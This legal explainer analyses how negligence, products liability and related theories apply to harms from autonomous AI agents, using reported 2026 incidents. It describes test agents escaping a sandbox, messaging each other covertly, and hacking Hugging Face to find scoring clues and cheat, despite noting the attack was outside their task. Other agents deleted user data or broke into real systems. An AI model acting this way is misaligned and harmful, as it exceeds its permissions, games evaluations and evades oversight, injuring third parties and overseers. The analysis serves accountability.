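# General legal theories for harms caused by autonomous AI agents: negligence, products liability, unjust enrichment, unfair competition and nuisance

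## What happens when an AI agent causes harm and no AI statute applies

Civil liability law lets someone who has suffered harm ask a court to make another party pay for it, give up what it gained, or stop. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human supervision. Few legislatures have specified who is liable when an agent causes harm. Where they have not, victims must rely on general theories that judges and lawmakers developed for road accidents, exploding bottles, factory smoke and dishonest traders. The main ones are negligence, products liability, unjust enrichment, unfair competition and nuisance. Most lawsuits so far are in the United States, so American courts will play a large part in deciding how well these theories fit AI agents.

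The question became practical in the summer of 2026, when the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' computers.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers that run the live service of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days at OpenAI's premises. Two of the investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third came from the research group Redwood Research.

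OpenAI ran the test itself, on its own models and computers, to measure how well the models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. To see the full extent of what the models could do, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its commercial products, so the sandbox was the main remaining safeguard.

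Two months earlier, in May, agents in training that OpenAI meant to keep apart had begun leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. By 26 May, some of them had used that server to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents taking the hacking test gained administrator rights over the server, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

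The agents carried on until the volume of their traffic knocked out the server late on 4 July. On 5 July the incident team found signs of a takeover, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's statement that it paused "a number of evaluations" while it dealt with the flaw, which suggests that it didn't pause all of them. On 7 July OpenAI approved a restart, and its researchers began launching tens of thousands of agents on the test. By the next day agents had found a new way onto the internet and a new place to leave messages.

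About 1,200 agents joined this second message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They used login credentials that had leaked online and flaws in Hugging Face's software. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, got full control of at least one machine, and took production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also copied private files that Hugging Face was storing for its users, and hijacked an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company.

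The agents were looking for clues to the test's scoring so that they could cheat. Some noted in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably outside their task, but went ahead anyway. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its version of the test did not contain the check they were trying to fool, so the attack gained them nothing. A court valuing OpenAI's gain from the breach will soon have to address that fact.

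Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. It connected them to the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. One of the main takeaways Fortune (2026) drew from the technical report was that for about a week OpenAI did not know what its agents had done.

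Lawyers will probably focus mostly on the six weeks between 26 May and 7 July, because several theories depend on what a defendant knew or should have known. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. In its defence, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI describes the episode as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

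OpenAI says the late-May observations had not reached the leaders who handled the 5 July incident. This is a weaker legal excuse than it sounds, because courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their jobs as known to the company. But courts disagree about how far to combine knowledge that different employees held separately.

Almost all the public information about what OpenAI knew comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or its own investigation, and they did not see its technical report before publication. Their evidence is strongest on what the agents did, but they had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for much of the reading, so the counts of agents are estimates. Platformer pointed out that no American regulation required OpenAI to publish this much detail, so the next victim may get less information.

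Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The known damage is therefore repair costs, staff time and lost confidentiality. Because nobody was hurt and no property was physically damaged, some theories will be much harder to use than others.

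### Other harms of the same year

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins, and Anthropic later added a fourth, from January. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner, identified in the July account as Irregular. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because the names matched, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

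These cases differ from OpenAI's on the question of blame because the agents used internet access that people had left open, and two companies share responsibility for that. Anthropic wrote in July that checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the logs live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It first called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, but later revised that view and found "recklessness" in the models. In tort law (the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract), recklessness is a defendant's conscious disregard of a serious risk, and the defendant here would be Anthropic. Recklessness in a model does not establish recklessness in the company, although a company that knew its models had this tendency would have more to explain. Anthropic says it had described milder forms of the behaviour in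 earlier publications.

A deployer, meaning whoever puts a model to work, can also be a public body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Testers there had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

AI agents can also harm governments. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). It was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*), so an agent can end up in someone else's system even when nobody has set it a hacking exercise. The prime minister said the agent was not believed to have reached personal information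 (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*), but he was angry that OpenAI took months to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). A court would struggle to calculate damages for that kind of harm.

Agents also harm the people who use them. In April 2026, an agent deleted three months of customer data at PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the company's founder blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while much of the internet blamed him. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* describes a law professor who lost an entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Users have normally accepted the supplier's terms of service, which often limit what the supplier will pay. Hugging Face, by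 contrast, was the target of a break-in and never agreed to let OpenAI's agents in on any terms.

A chatbot can also injure its user, for instance by encouraging suicidal thoughts. Families began suing chatbot companies over users' suicides in 2024. In one respect these cases are the most familiar to courts, which have compensated bodily injury for longer than any other harm.

### What a civil claim is and who can bring one

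In a civil claim, one party (the plaintiff or claimant) asks a court for a remedy against another (the defendant). Because the defendant does not face prison, the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial, and the plaintiff usually has to show only that its version of events is more likely than not to be true.

Every legal theory has elements that a plaintiff must prove, and a claim fails if any one of them is missing. Defendants try to get such claims thrown out early by filing a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the facts in the plaintiff's complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a claim. If the case survives, it moves to discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In a case like Hugging Face's, discovery could supply the missing evidence, since OpenAI has the internal messages of May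 and June.

The plaintiff also needs standing, the right to bring this particular case. In American federal courts, that requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. State courts set their own rules. Hugging Face would have little trouble showing an injury, and neither would a user whose private files the agents copied. A member of the public who was only alarmed by news of the breach has no claim for damages. Statutes often let an attorney general sue on the public's behalf without any injury to the office itself. Campaign groups have the most difficulty establishing standing, but ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that one of them, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI over the breach on 29 September.

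The federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows private suits, but its main offences require someone to have knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. According to OpenAI, no human directed the attack, so a plaintiff would have to argue that the agents' purposes count as the company's.

### Damages, disgorgement and injunctions

Suppose, with invented figures, that Hugging Face spent $3 million on repairs and that OpenAI had saved $10 million by testing under weaker controls.

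Damages compensate the claimant for its loss, so a court would award $3 million. American courts can add punitive damages when a defendant has behaved especially badly, but ordinary carelessness is not enough.

Disgorgement takes away the defendant's gain, regardless of what the claimant lost. Here that would be $10 million if the court accepted that money saved on safety is a gain made at Hugging Face's expense, which is far from certain. Disgorgement is attractive to claimants when their loss is small or hard to measure and the defendant's gain is large. Restitution, a related remedy, is often narrower and returns to the claimant what the defendant took from it.

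An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and it may involve no money. A court might forbid OpenAI to run such tests until an outside expert has checked the sandbox. This remedy matters most to people who worry more about the next incident than the last one, but the claimant generally has to show that the harm threatens to continue or recur. OpenAI would certainly point out that it shut down the hacking test and began rebuilding its containment after July.

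### Why nobody can sue the AI

Only a legal person can be a defendant. Humans are legal persons, and so are companies, because legislatures have given companies the power to own property, make contracts and appear in court. No American legislature has done this for AI systems, and Utah and Idaho have passed statutes against it. An AI model has no bank account to pay damages from. An injunction against it would also be pointless, because the people who can switch it off or retrain it work for someone else.

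The word "agent" causes some confusion because in law it means a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal. An employer, for example, must pay for many of the wrongs its employees commit at work. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise judge-made law and influence courts but do not bind them, holds that a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense. Lawyers treat a program as a tool of whoever uses it.

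A claimant therefore has to find a person or company to hold liable. The candidates may include the developer that trained the model, the deployer, the firm that built the environment it ran in, and the user who gave it the task. In the PocketOS case, each of them can blame the others. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI filled nearly every role, so it has few others to blame. California has also barred defendants from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

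### The theories side by side

The table gives the usual American rules, and California's for unfair competition. States vary in the details.

| Theory | What the claimant must prove | Who can sue | What the court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm | The person or company harmed | Damages; punitive damages for much worse than carelessness |
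| Products liability | The thing was a product, it was defective in manufacture, design or warnings, and the defect caused injury or damage to other property | Injured users and bystanders | Damages, usually not for pure economic loss (financial loss without injury or property damage) |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity is uncommon and highly risky even when people take reasonable care, and that risk caused the harm | Those who suffer physical harm to themselves or their property | Damages, with no need to prove carelessness |
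| Unjust enrichment | The defendant gained a benefit at the claimant's expense and has no right to keep it | The person at whose expense the defendant gained | Restitution or disgorgement |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent; private claimants must also show that it cost them money or property | Public prosecutors; private claimants with such a loss | Injunction and restitution, no damages; civil penalties in public suits |
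| Public nuisance | The defendant unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety | Public authorities; private claimants whose harm differs in kind from everyone else's | An order to end the nuisance; damages for private claimants with such harm |
| Trespass to chattels (movable property, including computers) | The defendant intentionally interfered with the claimant's property and caused harm | Whoever possesses the property | Damages; sometimes an injunction |

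## The case for negligence

A negligence claim has four elements: a duty to take reasonable care, a breach of that duty, causation, and damage of a kind the law compensates. American courts apply negligence to almost every risky activity, including new ones.

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School gives the fullest defence of negligence as the main rule for AI in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most scholars who have written on AI liability instead prefer products liability or some form of strict liability. Ramakrishnan starts from current law, under which he says negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. He argues that courts should keep it as the basis of AI liability because each of the more specialised theories developed around a particular kind of activity. Foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's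 chatbots and agents, can write software, advise patients, sell insurance or attack a computer network, so rules designed for one kind of business will often fit them badly. A duty to take reasonable care can apply to all these uses. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a related but broader argument against the common view that fast technological change calls for equally fast lawmaking.

### What the duty covers

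Much of what can go wrong with a model happens before anyone sells it, or without any sale. Ramakrishnan gives several examples. A thief steals a badly guarded model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and let anyone who has them run it. A developer lends an unreleased model to an outside tester without checking whether the tester's staff are trustworthy. Another developer keeps its model in-house but uses it to promote the company's chatbots in online forums, where it encourages a stranger's delusions until he attacks his brother. In each case a court can ask whether the developer took reasonable care. In a precedent for the theft example, Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that an organisation holding anthrax owed a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

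Internal use is the most relevant category for the Hugging Face breach, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Negligence also covers training. OpenAI later found that agents in a training run that contributed to this model had increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and probing network settings, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. A claimant could therefore argue that the carelessness began during training, before anyone gave the model a hacking test.

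### The Hand test

Courts need some way to decide how much care is reasonable. The best-known answer comes from Judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant should take a precaution if its burden (B) is smaller than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the amount of the reduction. Suppose a safeguard costs $8 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm from 2% to 1%. The expected harm falls by $10 million a year, from $20 million to $10 million, which is more than the safeguard costs, so a developer that does without it is negligent. A second safeguard that also costs $8 million a year and cuts the chance from 1% to 0.5% would reduce the expected harm by only $5 million, so the developer may leave it out. Supporters of strict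 liability object that if the harm then happens anyway, the victims bear the whole $1 billion because the developer was not negligent.

Ramakrishnan accepts it because AI models bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer for them. A court applying negligence can count those benefits. Suppose the first safeguard also makes the model refuse many harmless medical questions, which costs patients $5 million a year. The full cost is then $13 million and the saving is $10 million, so the court shouldn't require the safeguard. A developer that had to pay for all harm, whether or not it was careful, would install it anyway, because the safeguard and the remaining payouts would total $18 million, compared with $20 million in expected payouts without it. The developer would ignore the patients' loss because it doesn't bear that loss.

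Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model answering questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it has good reason to make the model refuse far too often. Some economists reply that the government should keep strict liability and subsidise useful AI. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's incentive to block a particular kind of answer, and that a legislature is unlikely to design one detailed enough to do so. Another argument for strict liability, which an English court made in 1880 about a dangerous machine, is that a business unable to pay for the damage it does ought to close. He replies that liability has probably already driven some very useful products, such as vaccines, off the market.

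These examples mostly concern information that people rely on or misuse. They apply less well to an agent that breaks into a stranger's servers, because the break-in benefits no third party. Ramakrishnan largely accepts this, writing that a carefully drawn rule of strict liability for clear malfunctions would avoid most of his objection. He still prefers negligence for such malfunctions, partly because he thinks it gives a developer facing bankruptcy more reason to be careful. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, see less need for one main rule and would use negligence for some AI harms and products liability, strict liability or new legislation for others.

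The Hand test is also less exact than it looks. If the $8 million safeguard cut the risk from 2% to 1.5%, it would prevent only $5 million in expected harm, and the test would no longer require it. But nobody can measure a difference of half a percentage point in the risk of an accident that has hardly ever happened. Juries also rarely do this calculation. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

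### Where the standard of care comes from

In an established trade, a jury can look at what other firms do, but there are few leading AI developers, and their practices are only a few years old. Custom is also only evidence of what care is reasonable. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that missed storm warnings because they lacked working radios, Hand held that a whole industry can fall below reasonable care. OpenAI therefore couldn't win simply by showing that its rivals ran hacking tests in the same way.

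The same principle may give legal weight to voluntary technical standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that American courts look for reasonable practice, not merely common practice. A claimant could therefore present the framework as a description of what a careful developer does, and a developer that had followed it could use it as a defence.

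A company's safety policies can also help show what reasonable care requires. California and New York now require the largest developers to publish theirs, and the California policies must address the risk of a catastrophe caused by a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A company that broke its own published rule would look bad to a jury. But courts usually treat internal policies as evidence, not as the legal standard, because otherwise the companies with the strictest policies would face the most liability.

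Published evaluations help to show what a developer should have known. Ramakrishnan quotes a report in which AI companies described models circumventing constraints and taking "reckless excessive measures" to complete difficult tasks. The evaluation group METR published it on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI restarted its hacking test. After that, a large developer would struggle to argue that nobody in the industry had thought of this kind of behaviour.

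The scholars Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi have suggested holding AI developers to a professional standard like the one for doctors. Courts traditionally judge doctors largely by what competent colleagues do. That works less well in a field with no licensing body and little agreement about good practice. It would also let the industry set its own standard, which Hand refused to let the tugboat owners do.

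### The Hugging Face breach, element by element

**Duty.** According to the American Law Institute's most recent Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. The limit to physical harm is a problem for Hugging Face because courts seldom recognise a duty to protect strangers from pure economic loss. The company would have to argue that the agents damaged its property by taking over its machines, or persuade a court to widen the duty.

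Hugging Face would have less trouble showing that it was a likely victim. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent in training that searched Hugging Face's site on 13 May using a user's leaked access token. On 26 May, other agents used six leaked tokens there and set up a web proxy, a program that relays internet traffic. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July attack, but the events of May show that its agents already treated Hugging Face as a place to look for answers. Discovery could show whether anyone at OpenAI noticed this at the time.

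The decisions most open to attack as breaches of duty are the one on 27 June to let the test continue and the one on 7 July to restart it. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI stopped giving new research tasks a login that many of them had shared, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restricted the requests that agents could make to the software server. A jury might find two days of repairs reasonable after an ordinary outage but much too little after agents had taken administrator control. OpenAI would reply that the agents got out in July through a different flaw that nobody knew about.

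The Hand test helps Hugging Face because some of the missing precautions look cheap. The technical report says that the guardrails on OpenAI's commercial products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, and OpenAI had already paid to develop those guardrails. The filters that block hacking had to be off for the test to work, but a detector that only alerted staff would not necessarily have affected the results.

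The choice of test questions is also open to criticism. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Removing them, or giving agents an acceptable way to give up, might have taken away much of the motive to cheat. OpenAI can answer that it discovered the pattern only after the incident, and that a test of a model's limits needs some tasks that no model has solved. American courts generally don't let a claimant use a defendant's later improvements to prove earlier carelessness, but may allow this to show that a precaution was possible.

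**Causation.** Hugging Face must show that OpenAI's carelessness, and not just its test, caused the harm. This is simple to show for the restart, because the agents would not have been running to attack anyone if the test had stayed off. It is harder to show for the decision of 27 June, because if staff had stopped the test that day, OpenAI might have made the same repairs and restarted it, leading to the same breach.

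Hugging Face could respond that, according to the technical report, the agents that built the second message board on 8 July had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. If they learned the habit then, OpenAI's failure to act on what its staff saw in late May may have contributed to the attack in July.

Ramakrishnan expects judges to be lenient about causation once they have seen strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, this is enough to support a finding that the negligence caused it. OpenAI could also argue that the agents' own unforeseeable choices broke the chain of causation.

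Hugging Face would claim its repair bills and staff costs as damage. Others might also have claims, since Axios reports that the agents reached a user's account on another service, which OpenAI didn't name.

### A wider duty for agents that behave like criminals

Ramakrishnan admits that current negligence law would leave some obvious victims uncompensated. For example, a developer might carelessly train a sales agent that defrauds a customer. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender could not sue accountants over a careless audit it had relied on, because the accountants owed outsiders no duty to protect them from financial loss. Under that rule, the developer would owe the customer no duty either.

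He illustrates how odd this is with the example of a famous stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and starts giving share tips. Anyone who foolishly follows the tips has no claim against the trader, and existing doctrine would treat the AI developer the same way. If a chatbot draws a child into sexual conversation, the child may also have no claim in negligence, because courts recognise a duty to avoid causing emotional distress only in narrow situations.

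A general duty to prevent financial loss or distress would go too far. Even a duty limited to fraud could make a programming teacher liable for what a student later does online. Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower duty for developers to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a comparable human did it. The claimant would still have to prove carelessness, but the claim would no longer fail at the start because the loss was financial or emotional.

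This reform would help Hugging Face a great deal, because breaking into computers is a crime when a person does it. However, Ramakrishnan usually describes the duty as one about releasing a model, and OpenAI never released the research model. He would presumably include escapes, since elsewhere he puts losing control of a model alongside releasing it, and he cites the breach as evidence that internal use is dangerous. A court adopting his rule should state expressly that it covers escapes.

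Ramakrishnan bases the new duty partly on promises that leading developers have made to governments, including that of the United States, to guard against this sort of behaviour. He argues that the developers shouldn't now be able to deny responsibility for it. Normally a person can hold someone to a promise in this way only after relying on it, and Hugging Face didn't rely on anything OpenAI told the White House. Ramakrishnan answers that governments obtained the promises partly to protect victims like Hugging Face, and may have held back from regulating because of them. He acknowledges that this extends the usual doctrine. A cautious judge might well prefer to leave the extension to a legislature.

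### Can an outsider prove carelessness?

Critics of negligence doubt that outsiders can prove what a careful AI developer would have done, because the developer has the logs, the messages and most of the experts. Even the independent inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was not asked to cover the warnings of May and June, on which much of the case for breach of duty depends. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

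Ramakrishnan thinks this objection exaggerates the problem. A court doesn't need to know what happened inside the model to find negligence, just as it doesn't need neuroscience to decide whether a driver was careless. In cases about dangerous cars, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decisions about when to sell and its accident rates. Discovery can produce the same kind of evidence about an AI company. He cites the detailed allegations about OpenAI's testing made by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT. They allege, among other things, that the company squeezed months of planned safety work into a week. OpenAI says that its testing was thorough.

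He accepts that gathering such evidence is slow and expensive, which lowers the settlement victims can expect and may deter some from suing. His second reform, which he calls the behavioral malfunction doctrine, would deal with this problem. It resembles the old rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless, even without evidence of exactly what went wrong.

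Under the new doctrine, a claimant who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the question of carelessness to a jury without further evidence of how the developer behaved. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. In a more aggressive version, the developer would be found careless unless it proved otherwise. A malfunction might be defined as conduct that would be criminal in a human, that violates clear public expectations of safety, or that the developer specifically intended to prevent. The Hugging Face attack seems to meet all three definitions, including the last, since OpenAI says the sandbox was there to keep the agents off the internet.

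The comparison with the barrel is the weak point, because people know from long experience that barrels seldom fall out of windows when workers take care, but nobody has comparable experience of AI agents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had break-ins in 2026. Perhaps both were careless, or perhaps a careful developer can't yet prevent such incidents. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that negligence fails in the second situation, because a court can't identify any precaution the developer should have taken.

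Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead at all can be careless if the remaining risk is too high. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also says he found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by arguing that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead argue that they took reasonable precautions.

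His reply is more convincing for the sale of a model than for a test. If courts treated hacking tests as too risky to run, developers would know less about what their models can do. Ramakrishnan himself worries that liability discourages companies from looking for danger. For tests, it is probably more useful to ask whether the developer could have contained the experiment better. The Hugging Face evidence suggests several ways OpenAI could have done so.

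Making proof easier also gives claimants less reason to uncover and publicise what happened inside the company, because they can win by pointing to the malfunction. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this drawback but thinks it would be unfair to impose extra expense on a victim with a good case just to inform the public. A claimant who wants punitive damages still has to show how badly the company behaved.

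### What courts have decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on negligence by a chatbot's operator. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the airline's site said that it didn't accept applications after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal called the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, "a remarkable submission".

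That last point applies easily to agents, since a company can't escape liability by treating its software as a separate party. The tribunal's approach to proof also favors claimants. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care without any evidence of how the airline built or tested the chatbot, which is close to Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine in practice. But this was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned the company that deployed the chatbot, not the developer of the underlying model. Above all, the duty depended on a commercial relationship, so the ruling offers little guidance on what a developer owes to a stranger whose servers its agents attack.

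An American case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, came closer to testing a developer's care. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the suit, which was brought against a chatbot company over a teenager's suicide. Ramakrishnan takes this as a sign that victims of serious misbehaviour will usually be able to reach a jury. By January 2026 the parties had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the company had taken reasonable care.

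By contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled in December 2025 that a developer was not liable for its chatbot's false output. A user named Liang had asked the chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot said it was right, said that he would receive 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the same court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes this as the first Chinese ruling on a developer's liability for false AI output, and says that users must prove both fault and harm.

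The court hasn't published the full judgment, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) summarises its reasoning. The judges treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so Liang had to show fault. They said a provider must strictly review illegal and harmful content, warn users clearly that answers may be wrong, and use industry-standard accuracy measures. They found that the company had met these duties, that Liang had suffered no actual harm, and that the chatbot's promise of money didn't bind the company. Neither side appealed.

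This standard is more lenient than Hand's, because matching the industry average was largely enough. The court said it would expect more of AI used in medicine or counselling, and by the same logic it might expect more of an agent that can act on other people's computers. Some of its reasoning wouldn't help a developer in OpenAI's position. The judges thought it unrealistic to check every answer to an unlimited range of questions, whereas OpenAI chose the tasks in its own test and could stop the test at any time. A warning on the screen can protect only the people who see it, and Hugging Face wasn't using OpenAI's agents when they broke in, so no notice to users could have protected it.

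## The case for products liability

The Hangzhou court required Liang to prove fault because it classed the chatbot as a service. If the judges had called it a product, he could have argued that it was defective without having to prove that the company was careless. Products liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm that their defective products cause. A claimant needs to know less about what happened inside the company, because the argument is mainly about the product.

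According to Ramakrishnan, Catherine Sharkey of New York University is probably the most prominent defender of applying products liability to AI. She first developed the approach in 2024, mainly for AI medical devices. In a later article, Abraham and Sharkey argue that the law of defective design avoids much of the "black-box" problem, the difficulty of finding out why a model did something, because a court can decide whether a product was reasonably safe without knowing what went on inside it.

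In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, legal scholar Maarten Herbosch (2025) applies products liability to AI agents, arguing that today's agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume. The developer chooses the training data and safeguards, can spread the cost of safety through its prices, and is often the only party able to find or fix a fault. Economists generally want such a party, the "least cost avoider", to pay because it can prevent the harm most cheaply. Herbosch would still hold users responsible for risks they understood, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate.

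### The three kinds of defect

A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a weak spot in one glass bottle out of a million. The maker is liable no matter how careful it was. This is the strictest part of products liability, but it seldom fits AI because every copy of a model is normally the same. A corrupted copy or a faulty sensor would count, but most harmful outputs come from training, and Herbosch says courts usually treat those as design problems.

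Herbosch would change this for bad training data. If the data makes an agent perform badly, he considers it equivalent to a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable. His proposal might also cover the training that OpenAI found had rewarded its agents for cheating, since OpenAI did not set out to build a model that searches other people's computers for answers. But almost any mistake a model makes stems partly from its training, so without a clear limit, the rule would make developers pay for nearly every error. Herbosch also thinks society should sometimes bear part of the risk of useful AI.

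A **design defect** affects every copy, because the maker's plan was itself unsafe. Most claims about AI agents would be of this kind.

A product is defective for **failure to warn** if its maker left out a reasonable warning about a danger it knew or should have known about. Herbosch values warnings because they let users protect themselves and make it fairer to blame those who ignore them. A good warning is hard to write for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer. "This agent may take unexpected actions" would be true but do little to help users protect themselves. Claimants must also show that a proper warning would have changed what happened, so someone who never read the existing warnings may lose.

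### What would a safer agent look like?

American courts use two main tests for defective design. Under the **consumer expectations test**, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect in normal or foreseeable use. The **risk-utility test** compares the dangers of the design with its benefits, and the result usually depends on whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. Some states use one test and some use both.

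If PocketOS sued over the design of the coding agent that deleted its data, it could argue that an ordinary user doesn't expect a coding assistant to destroy live data without being asked. However, California's Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that this consumer expectations test is for cases in which users know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Few people have much experience with agents, so a court might not let PocketOS rely on the test. Another problem with the test is that people expect less safety from agents as more of them fail in public.

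Under the risk-utility test, PocketOS would have to propose a specific safer design. The agent could have asked a person before any permanent deletion, or had access only to a test copy of the data. The system could also have kept deleted files for a week. These changes to the software around the model are much easier to prove feasible than a model that never exceeds its instructions, which perhaps nobody yet knows how to train.

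Suppose a pause before permanent deletions costs users $2 million a year in lost time and prevents 100 losses of $50,000 each. The pause saves $5 million, more than it costs, so a design without it is defective. A pause before every command might cost $60 million and prevent only ten more losses, worth $500,000, so the maker may leave it out.

This is close to the Hand test for negligence, and Ramakrishnan says that design and warning claims are often negligence claims in substance. One difference is the burden of proof. The California jury instruction he quotes requires the claimant to show only that the defendant made or sold the product, that the claimant was harmed, and that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant must then prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on products liability is less favorable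 to claimants, who must normally identify a reasonable alternative design.

Products liability already has a malfunction doctrine, which is the model for the one Ramakrishnan wants to add to negligence. If a new car's steering fails on an empty road, a jury may infer a defect without knowing which part broke.

### Is software a product?

The 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. It adds that other things, such as electricity, can count if people distribute and use them in a similar way. Software is not tangible, so the argument is about how closely its distribution and use resemble those of tangible property.

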